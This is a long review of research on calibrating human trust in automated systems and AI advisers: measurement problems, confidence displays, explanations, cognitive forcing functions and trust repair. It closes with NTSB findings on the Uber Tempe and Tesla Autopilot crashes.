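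Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and capability. They regard this as an improvement, but a correlation measures how consistently trust rises with capability, not how much it rises. The clerk's colleague, who always expects 10 points too little, has a perfect correlation of 1. So would someone who expected 83.9%, 83% and 80% from a system with true rates of 99%, 90% and 60%, even though those expectations vary only a tenth as much as the true rates. A correlation can therefore miss both a constant error and very poor resolution.

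Eighteen papers measured behaviour, and some compared it with an ideal. In one, Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking each image themselves or by delegating it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate for a given reliability of the aid. Delegating more than that, say 18, might count as overtrust, and delegating fewer, say 10, as undertrust. This method avoids the problem of scales, but it doesn't show why people delegate, since someone may delegate 18 images to save effort. It also suits automation that gives advice better than automation that acts for itself, since a driver can't accept or reject each decision of a self-driving car.

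This evidence comes from 40 online and 61 laboratory studies. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies. Most participants were members of the public or students, even for tasks that normally require training, such as baggage screening, and they seldom had much to lose. Trust by definition involves vulnerability, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a clerk who could lose her job over a missed error.

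Within those limits, people without special help could generally tell good systems from bad ones. But some studies found that people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. Poor resolution produces this pattern, and a single average of the gap between actual and warranted trust would largely hide it.

### Whether better calibration means better performance

Calibration matters in practice mainly because it should help people work better with a system. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested this with students who used an automated screener to help them search X-ray images of luggage. They measured calibration in three ways: how accurately people judged the screener's reliability, how much those judgements changed when its reliability changed, and how much trust changed when its reliability changed. Only the accuracy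 of people's judgements was significantly related to how well they did. Together, the three measures explained 9% of the variation in task performance and 4% in detecting the screener's failures.

That is a weak relationship for an idea that has guided so much research. One reason may be that skill at reading X-rays matters more than a person's opinion of the screener. Another is that people can correctly estimate a system's average reliability without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Dora could tell a researcher that the system was right 80% of the time and still accept its suggestions at random. Merritt and colleagues also acknowledged a problem with the measures of sensitivity, which is that people whose trust changes dramatically with reliability may be overreacting.

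*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also reports that feedback intended to help people calibrate their trust did not make their use of an automated aid more accurate. These results suggest that matching overall trust to overall reliability achieves little unless people can also recognise individual errors.

### The argument against calibration as a general aim

Benk and Sokol, who described the hiker who came to harm by following accurate advice, doubt that calibration suits many of the decisions to which researchers now apply it. This objection is more basic than a disagreement about which measure to use.

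They distinguish small-world problems, in which people can list the possible situations and consequences, from large-world problems, in which they can't. In a small-world problem, such as the customs firm's, people may know the probabilities or be able to find them out. The hiker faces a large-world problem. Nobody can say in advance which path will avoid an injury, so there may be no correct answer to judge the advice against.

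Benk and Sokol also see decisions as having levels. Before choosing a path, the hiker has to choose how to decide, and before that, work out what matters and what the options are. Following an AI system's advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way of deciding. Others include applying a rule, relying on routine or taking a small step that is easy to reverse. Calibrated trust helps the hiker judge whether the adviser is trustworthy, but it doesn't help the hiker decide whether to delegate at all, or notice that nobody has mentioned turning back. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people with these earlier questions.

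Benk and Sokol consider two replies. The first is that people judge decisions by their results. Most would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, however good the reasoning behind it. They accept that this makes their alternative hard to put into practice, but they treat it as a fact about psychology that doesn't defeat their argument.

The second reply is that calibration only needs a more precise definition, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. Benk and Sokol answer that Guo's framework works because it assumes that someone has already settled the options and the value of each outcome. They also discuss Hullman and colleagues' finding that studies of AI-assisted decisions often don't specify the problem well enough to determine what a good decision would have been. Hullman and colleagues recommend specifying it, and treating studies that don't as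 descriptions of behaviour that don't judge its quality. Benk and Sokol fear that this would exclude the most interesting decisions from rigorous study. Even if they're right, researchers can't conclude that people trusted a system too much without a standard for what counts as a good decision.

Their argument is strongest as a limit on where to use the measures in this section. For example, a firm shouldn't calculate an over-reliance rate for career advice by deciding afterwards which suggestions were "wrong". The argument is a weaker reason to turn from trust to other kinds of assistance, because people would have to decide how far to trust those too. An AI tool that listed the hiker's options could leave out the best one, and a hiker who trusted the list would be less likely to think of it. Experienced guides could test some of this by examining a sample of such lists and counting how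 often an obvious option was missing, even if they didn't know which path would have been safest.

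## Correcting trust that is too high or too low

Once the customs firm knows that a clerk trusts its system too much or too little, it can try to change what she knows, how she makes decisions or how the system behaves. A general warning to be careful works poorly because it makes people reject more of the system's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows a system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right at the moment, or about a particular answer.

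In an early test, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

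A display like this helps only if the confidence it shows is accurate. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was well calibrated on eight of the 20, meaning high when it was right or low when it was wrong. On seven it was high when the AI was wrong or low when it was right, and on five it was medium.

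Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated confidence and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence. The paper reports these gains as "+20%" and "+2%", but they are differences in the percentage of correct answers. For example, someone who solved 26% of the puzzles alone, the average in a pilot study, would solve 46% with a 20-point gain.

Participants followed the labels whether or not the labels were accurate. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they mostly switched if the AI's confidence was high and mostly kept their own answer if its confidence was low.

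The size of the difference is less certain. The two kinds of label came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of it. Each participant also saw both kinds of label. Of the 15 high or low labels, eight were right and seven were wrong, so nobody could have learned to rely on them or to reverse them.

Participants rated advice as more useful when the AI was confident (2.48 out of 4) than when it was not (1.87). Calibration affected their ratings much less, with well-calibrated advice rated 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09. A developer who relies on user ratings therefore has a reason to make a system sound more confident than it should.

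Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence can sometimes make people more accurate, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly. But exaggeration can waste time when errors take long to fix. Suppose the customs system shows 99% confidence in a draft that has a 90% chance of being right. A clerk who believes the score will skip the check. With the figures used earlier, skipping it leads to an average loss of 65 minutes per draft, while checking would take about 30.

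### Learning to read a misleading score

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Participants judged whether each prediction was right using only the AI's confidence score, then immediately learned the answer. One group saw reasonable scores, while two others saw scores that were too high or too low. A fourth group saw reversed scores, so high confidence meant the prediction was probably wrong.

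When the system's confidence scores were too high, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% reached with reasonable scores. When the scores were reversed, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of that group were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. People seem to learn much more easily that a system is overconfident than that high confidence means it is more likely to be wrong.

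Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI reports, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to that confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A person with those values would take a reported 50% to mean about 65%, and a reported 90% to mean about 89%.

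After each answer, b and w change in proportion to how surprising the result was. If a person expects an answer to be right with 89% probability, a mistake is a surprise of 0.89 and a correct answer is a surprise of 0.11. If people learned equally fast from both, one mistake would lower their general trust by about as much as eight correct answers would raise it. The fitted learning rates differed between right and wrong answers, so the real ratio varies, but the equation helps explain why a single failure can reduce trust in a good system so much.

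The customs clerk would find this kind of learning much harder. She may not find out about her mistakes until weeks later, if at all, and by then she may have forgotten the system's confidence scores. The firm could help by checking a sample of drafts each week and showing her the results next to the original scores.

### Explanations

Explanations often don't help people reject answers that rest on bad reasoning, though in principle they should. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people tend to avoid the effort of evaluating every explanation and instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is. The mere presence of explanations can improve that opinion. Since wrong answers come with explanations too, people may accept more wrong answers.

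For example, the customs system might choose the wrong tariff code and cite a line of the invoice as its reason. A clerk could find the mistake by comparing that line with the tariff rules, but if she only notices that the system gave a reason, she may trust the draft more than she would have without one.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites studies in which they had no effect or increased over-reliance. Fregosi and colleagues also warn that an incoherent or irrelevant explanation can lead people to reject a correct answer. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped when they showed where and why the AI might fail.

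In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, and that this effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. Designers who want to show both confidence and explanations should therefore test them together.

### Telling people about a system's limits

A simpler approach is to tell people what a system does badly before they start using it. In their skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues varied how they introduced the AI. One group saw no example predictions. Others saw examples with high confidence, examples with low confidence, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same.

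Only this last introduction had a reliable effect compared with seeing no examples, and only on people's ratings of individual predictions. Once the researchers controlled for participants' existing readiness to trust AI and a few other differences, it had no clear effect on answers to the longer questionnaire about the system as a whole. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or at its worst made no difference.

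When people rated individual predictions, the set of 15 cases they saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration on average, and the introduction added about 3%. A page of warnings is therefore a weak correction, though it costs little and a firm may have other reasons to provide it.

Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because the researchers didn't reveal which predictions were correct. Li and Steyvers's participants, who saw the right answer every time, learned a great deal in 50 trials. Using a system for longer doesn't teach people much about its accuracy unless they can see its mistakes.

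### Making people think first

If people don't examine the AI's reasoning, a designer can add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick decision and prompts more careful thought. Clinicians use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion in a study with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version people had to click to see its suggestion, in another they had to answer first, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds. Other participants either worked without AI or saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure.

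When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. They chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function and 49% for people working without AI. Forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the bad advice. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations made things worse, because none of the reported groups saw the AI's suggestions without explanations.

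Forcing made little difference to overall accuracy: people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing reduced people's accuracy when the AI was right from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its bad advice. That could still be worthwhile for the customs firm, where missing an error is far worse than doing an unnecessary check.

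People rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but no more difficult to work with. They liked these systems slightly less, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a firm that let its clerks choose their favourite design might end up with one that protects them poorly from the AI's mistakes.

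The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy demanding mental work. Among those who enjoy it, forcing significantly raised accuracy when the AI was wrong, from 2% to 11% for choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

Later work suggests that the type of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts an AI had produced for five writing tasks. Three tasks contained deliberate errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

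Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that answered them accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only against the group that considered changed steps, not against the control group. Someone deciding whether to add the questions at all needs the comparison with the control group. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the group with questions about assumptions had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the control group. Participants preferred the questions about changed steps, although the people who answered them accepted the most flawed drafts.

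Forcing people to think through every case also uses up the time the system is supposed to save. If the clerk had to complete each declaration before seeing the system's draft, she would spend the full 60 minutes on it. It makes more sense to require this only for the drafts that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong.

### Corrections that depend on the person's trust

An adaptive system intervenes only when someone seems to trust it too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right one and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

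Trust strongly affected what the doctors did when they disagreed with the AI. They switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These differences are much clearer than the weak average correlation between trust and reliance across people, perhaps because each trust rating came just before the next decision.

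One system reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% by giving reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance but did not reduce under-reliance, probably because a pause gives a doubtful person no new reason to accept the advice.

The method has two weaknesses. It depends on people rating their trust after every problem, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from how people used the system weren't accurate enough to replace the ratings. It also responds to how much people trust the system, whether or not that trust is warranted. If an AI were right 99% of the time, giving people arguments against its answers whenever they trusted it would probably do more harm than good.

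### Detecting overtrust from behaviour

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, avoid asking about trust. They compare three probabilities: the system's chance of doing a task correctly (P_auto), the person's chance of doing it correctly by hand (P_man), and the person's estimate of the system's chance (P_trust). Their definitions are:

- overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
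- undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Nobody can observe P_trust, but someone who hands a task to the system presumably thinks it will do better than they would. If P_man is actually higher than P_auto, the method counts this as overtrust. The method detects only errors of judgement that affect the choice. For example, someone who thinks a system is right 99% of the time when it is actually right 88% of the time will get no prompt if they would be right only 83% of the time themselves.

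Seventy people tested the method by inspecting roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each of 24 checkpoints they could examine the image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, while people in a preliminary test were right 83% and 79% of the time. In half of the groups, people saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if they had repeatedly made the worse choice over the last three checkpoints.

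Some participants began in good weather and then met a storm. Without the message, the share of checkpoints they inspected themselves rose only from 23% to 28%. With it, the share rose from 19% to 50%. It fell back to 22% when the weather improved, so the message hadn't simply made people trust the drone less in all weather.

Everyone could see a gauge of the drone's reliability throughout, but without the message people barely responded to the first change in the weather. This differs from McGuirl and Sarter's result with pilots, possibly because experienced pilots watch their instruments more closely than people doing a short online task. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people find it hard to stop overtrusting a system unless a new event prompts them.

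Even with the message, people left half of the storm inspections to a drone that did no better than chance. The experiment also didn't include questions about trust, so some people may have obeyed the message without changing their opinion of the drone. Okamura and Yamada propose comparing each option's expected value instead of its chance of success, to allow for people who use automation to save effort.

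Knowing P_man and P_auto during the task is the harder requirement. The researchers knew both because they controlled the weather and had tested other people beforehand. In a car, a steering wheel sensor could show whether the driver is ready to take over, but the car would still have to estimate whether the driver or the automation would do better on the next stretch of road.

### A classifier that asks for help

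A system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can act before a person makes a bad choice. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier that requests help based on its estimated ability and its human partner's trust. They call it a closed-loop system because each response from the person affects what the system does next.

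The system has three parts. A separate neural network estimates whether the classifier's label is right. A second model predicts the person's trust from the classifier's accuracy and confidence and from whether the person has followed its requests. The third part decides whether to ask for help. In the first round of experiments, it used a simple rule, under which the system asked for help whenever confidence fell below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points if the person ignored a request and rose by five points if the person stepped in without one. In the second round, a trained model made the decision using confidence and predicted trust.

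Each round had eight participants, all staff of HRL Laboratories, which developed the system and has applied for a patent on it. They worked with two classifiers, both right 80% of the time, on 50 images each. One used the trained estimate of its own accuracy. The other used the probability that an image classifier normally assigns to its chosen label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right.

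| First round, average per 50 images | Trained self-assessment | Ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|
| Times people took over when the classifier was right | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Classifier errors that people let through | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy of person and classifier together | 95% | 90% |

Both kinds of mistake fell by about half, which a general warning could not have achieved. People also reported about 34% more trust in the better classifier, although it was no more accurate. That increase seems justified, because a system that asks for help when it needs it is more useful than an equally accurate one that doesn't.

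But the experiment tested only the self-assessment, not the loop. Both classifiers adapted to their partner, so the experiment gives no evidence that predicting trust added anything to an accurate confidence score. The images were also clear photographs of things like birds and trucks, which people can identify at a glance, whereas a clerk who receives a difficult tariff question may not know the answer either.

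The rule in the first round could make overtrust worse. When a complacent person ignores requests for help, the threshold drops and the system asks less often, which gives the person less reason to pay attention. A safer rule would decide when to ask based on the risk of an error, and use the person's behaviour only to adjust how the system asks.

### A model of how experience shapes reliance

People also correct their own trust through experience. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models this as ordinary learning and memory, with no special mechanism for trust. Each experience leaves a memory of the situation, the choice and the outcome. When a similar situation arises, the model blends the outcomes of relevant memories to predict how well each option will work, then selects the one with the best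 predicted outcome.

How available a memory is depends on how often and how recently the experience occurred:

A = log(Σ t⁻ᵈ) + noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence, and d is the rate of forgetting, which the researchers set at 0.5. An occurrence from one minute ago contributes 1 to the sum, and one from 100 minutes ago contributes 0.1. Ten occurrences from 100 minutes ago are therefore as available as one from a minute ago. The model then adjusts for how closely each memory resembles the present situation.

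The researchers compared the model with data from 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, people could get a hint from an automated assistant, which answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The screen showed the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that supplied them, or both. The assistant failed when its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

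The model's estimates of the assistant's reliability ranged from 77% to 81% across the displays, while people's ranged from 74% to 82%. The researchers then used the model to simulate extra failures like those an enemy might cause by tampering with the system. These failures, either spread evenly over the session or concentrated in one part of it, reduced the assistant's overall reliability from 70% to about 63%.

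| Simulated failures | Share of trials on which the model chose the commander (only data age shown) |
|---|---|
| No extra failures | 28% |
| Spread over the whole session | 40% |
| Concentrated in the first third | 49% |

Concentrating the failures in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out. So in the model, early failures do more damage because it has few good memories to offset them. The alternative's performance also matters, since when the commander was the one who failed early, the model chose the commander only 10% of the time and relied too much on the assistant.

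Nobody tested these simulated failures on people. The model also fits poorly with the experiment in which people judged a system more harshly after its reliability had fallen. Because the model blends past outcomes, it should usually predict more trust in such a system than in one whose reliability was always at the lower level. People may react to the decline itself, which the model leaves out.

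### Training and experience of failure

In the same simulations, the model did better with only data age or only sensor count on display if it had first practised with both. Starting with less information put it at a disadvantage that took time to disappear. If people behave like the model, new users should see the most informative display first, even if their everyday one will be simpler.

Training should also include failures, since someone who has seen only successes cannot learn what a failure looks like. The clerk who expects the system to be right 83% of the time on every kind of invoice could work through 20 handwritten ones and see the right answer after each. If the system is right on 60% of handwritten invoices, she would typically see eight mistakes. She would see that many only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 83%, so an afternoon or two of practice could show her that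 the system is less accurate on handwritten invoices. The firm should choose those 20 invoices at random and tell her how common each type is. If it picked only the worst failures, she would learn to distrust the system too much.

This works for large differences. She could not learn from 20 drafts whether the system is right 96% or 98% of the time, so she would have to rely on the firm's tests. Training also wears off or goes out of date. Buçinca and colleagues report that in medicine, interventions at the moment of decision have improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about their biases in advance.

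### Trust repair

Trust repair means restoring trust after a failure has damaged it. A firm should attempt it only if the system deserves the trust. If a faulty update has made the customs system worse, the clerk's lower trust is correct, and an apology that restored it would create overtrust. If the developer has since fixed the fault, her lower trust is out of date, and it makes sense to try to raise it.

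Okamura and Yamada's experiment gives some evidence on how to do this, because other participants began in the storm and then flew in good weather. With the message, the share of checkpoints they inspected themselves fell from 45% to 22%. Without it, the share fell from 46% to 32%, which was not a statistically significant change. So a prompt can encourage people to try a recovered system again. But these participants hadn't seen the drone fail after a long period of working well, and they had little to lose, so they may have been easier to persuade than a clerk whose mistake held up a shipment.

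De Visser and colleagues have proposed a model of how trust becomes calibrated over time in human-robot teams. It is much less clear which words or actions repair trust without raising it too far. In the CRiDiT prototype, Ding and colleagues found that corrections raised the system's trustworthiness score, explanations didn't, and a constant warning had almost no visible effect. However, they didn't assign these responses at random.

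The safest way to repair the clerk's trust is probably to let her see the system work without depending on it. She could keep doing declarations by hand while the system drafts the same ones in the background, then compare the results at the end of the day. About 100 drafts in a row without an error would justify skipping the check again. If errors continued, the firm would learn that her distrust was right.

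### Choosing a correction

Once the firm has ruled out workload as the reason for the clerk's behaviour, the right correction depends on what is wrong with her trust.

| Diagnosis | Example | What to try | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is too high | She sends off unchecked drafts from a system that is right 80% of the time | Prompts when she makes a risky choice, and forcing functions on the most important drafts | She learns to dismiss the prompts, or rejects more correct drafts |
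| Trust is too low | She redoes drafts that are right 99% of the time | Independent test results, and a trial in which she compares drafts with her own work | Persuasive explanations raise her trust in wrong drafts too |
| Trust is too coarse | She expects the same accuracy from typed and handwritten invoices | Accurate confidence scores, results for each type of invoice, and practice with feedback | The scores are overconfident, or the practice cases are unrepresentative |
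| Trust is out of date | She still judges the system by how it worked before an update | A notice of the change, new tests and regular spot checks | Old experience outweighs the new evidence, or the tests are too small to show the change |

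## Automated vehicles

Drivers check a car's automation by watching the road, and an error they miss can kill someone within seconds. How much a driver should trust the automation depends first on which parts of driving it leaves to them.

### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineering, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) lists the driver's duties at this level as monitoring the automation, staying aware of the traffic, understanding the system's limits and being ready to take over at any moment. A driver can reasonably trust such a car to hold its lane on a clear motorway, but should never trust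 it to detect everything ahead, even after months of good performance. The design depends on the driver to catch whatever the car misses.

At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when alerted. The driver must trust the car to detect its limits and alert them early enough, and must judge how quickly they can take back control. At level 4, the car needs no driver within its area of operation, so a passenger's main decision is whether to ride in it.

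A company testing a car designed for level 4 may still put someone behind the wheel in case it fails. That person has the duties of a level 2 driver, however advanced the car is.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. This is the crash cited earlier to illustrate the limits of simulation. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains what the car did and what its operator was doing.

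The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such emergencies, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator to respond. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations that Volvo later simulated.

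The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

Nobody measured how much the operator trusted the car. Her training had covered how the system worked, and Uber prepared its operators for jaywalking pedestrians, so the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. But she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Those trips were very weak evidence of safety, though 73 probably felt like a lot. Even if none of them included a dangerous failure, they would show with 95% confidence only that such failures occur on fewer than about 4% of trips.

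The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make people worse at supervising it. The diagnosis is plausible, but someone may also watch television because supervising a car for hours is dull, even if they trust it very little.

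Uber's rules and its practices gave operators different impressions of how closely they needed to watch. The rules required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and operators could be fired for using a phone. But about five months before the crash, Uber had begun sending out cars with one operator instead of two. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Earlier on the same trip, this operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing in the car had alerted her.

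The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Autopilot in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, at about 71 mph, killing its driver. Autopilot, the level 2 system he was using, had steered the car into the paved area between the motorway and a diverging exit lane. The car's collision warning and emergency braking did not activate. Their designers had built and tested them to recognise other vehicles, not barriers.

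The NTSB counted more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations in Tesla's owner's manual. Tesla called the steering feature "Beta", a term for unfinished software, and said it did so to encourage vigilance. Every time a driver switched Autopilot on, the car displayed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel.

The system's name and its driver monitoring suggested that the car needed less supervision than the manual said. The NTSB notes that names such as Autopilot can add to public confusion about how much a car can do. The car checked for the driver's hands by sensing slight turning forces on the wheel. On this kind of road, at this speed and behind another vehicle, it gave its first visual warning only after three minutes without any such force. It sounded an alert 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that, then began to stop after five more seconds. A driver could therefore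 leave the wheel alone for three and a half minutes, or more than three miles at motorway speed. Someone who does this on every commute has good reason to think that the car can manage without him.

The driver's beliefs are harder to reconstruct. His phone had a game open at the time of the crash, and he had played during his commute every day that week, according to its logs. Yet he had told his wife that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, according to documents from the investigation. He therefore seems to have known about the fault that killed him. He may have expected to catch it in time, or assumed that the software Tesla had installed 11 days earlier had fixed it. Either would be a failure of specificity, since his general confidence in the car would have outweighed what he knew about one place on the road.

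The NTSB listed Autopilot's limitations and the driver's lack of response, due to distraction and overreliance, as the probable causes of the crash. It named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The NTSB also found overreliance in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and in a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck. In the Culver City crash, it also blamed Autopilot's design for letting the driver disengage from driving.

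Regulators and a jury later gave more weight to the design. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Autopilot that had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, but NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether this was enough. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 death in Key Largo, Florida, caused by a driver who was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the damages came to about $243 million. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was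 misleading.

A verdict divides blame but doesn't measure trust. NHTSA's finding comes closer to measuring it, because the finding compares what many drivers expected with what the system could do.

### Introductions, errors and uncertainty displays

Experiments can test whether higher trust makes people drive worse, which crash reports can't show. In *Introduction Matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people information about a level 3 car, meant either to raise or to lower their trust, before a 17-minute drive on a simulated motorway. Those given the favourable introduction looked at the road less. They took 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over when they had to avoid a collision, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 50.

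Seeing how an automated vehicle performs can quickly override what people were told beforehand. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin et al., 2025), 70 people first received information stressing the dangers of automated vehicles, information stressing their benefits, or neither. Which introduction they received explained about 43% of the variation in their initial trust. Everyone then watched recordings of two real rides. One went smoothly. In the other, the car couldn't get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from remote staff and didn't clearly explain why it needed help. Trust afterwards averaged about 5.2 out of 7 for the smooth ride and 3.4 for the faulty one, and the introductions no longer made a significant difference.

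The two results are compatible because Avetisyan and colleagues showed everyone an obvious failure, while Körber's participants had seen no such failure before they suddenly had to act. An introduction probably matters most before a driver has seen the car fail, which may take years with a reliable car.

Avetisyan and colleagues also asked about 19 emotions. Feelings of confidence accounted for about 47% of the effect of errors on trust, anxiety for 18% and hostility for 11%. These shares come from separate analyses, so they can't be added. The causal order is uncertain because people rated their emotions and trust at the same point, after each video. "Confident" and "secure" are so close in meaning to trust that the largest share may partly reflect people answering much the same question twice.

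An uncertainty display can show a driver when the car is close to its limits. In 2013 Helldin and colleagues tested one with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car driving itself through snow. One group saw a display that continuously showed the car's ability to keep driving itself. These drivers took control faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road, and they trusted the car less. Lower trust would normally lead people to watch more closely. The display seems to have improved temporal specificity, because drivers could look away while the car could handle the conditions and return their attention when it couldn't.

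A driver needs time to use such information. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied drivers' responses to a car's suggestions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. They first asked 315 people to rate, on a 21-point scale, how much they would gain or lose by each choice. The value of a choice is then

pG + (1 − p)L

where p is the stated accuracy of the suggestions, G is the rating of that choice if the suggestion is right, and L is its rating if the suggestion is wrong. Suppose a driver rates braking when told to at 8 if the suggestion is right and −2 if it is wrong, and rates ignoring it at −10 and 1. If the suggestions are 70% accurate, braking is worth 5 and ignoring the suggestion is worth −6.7.

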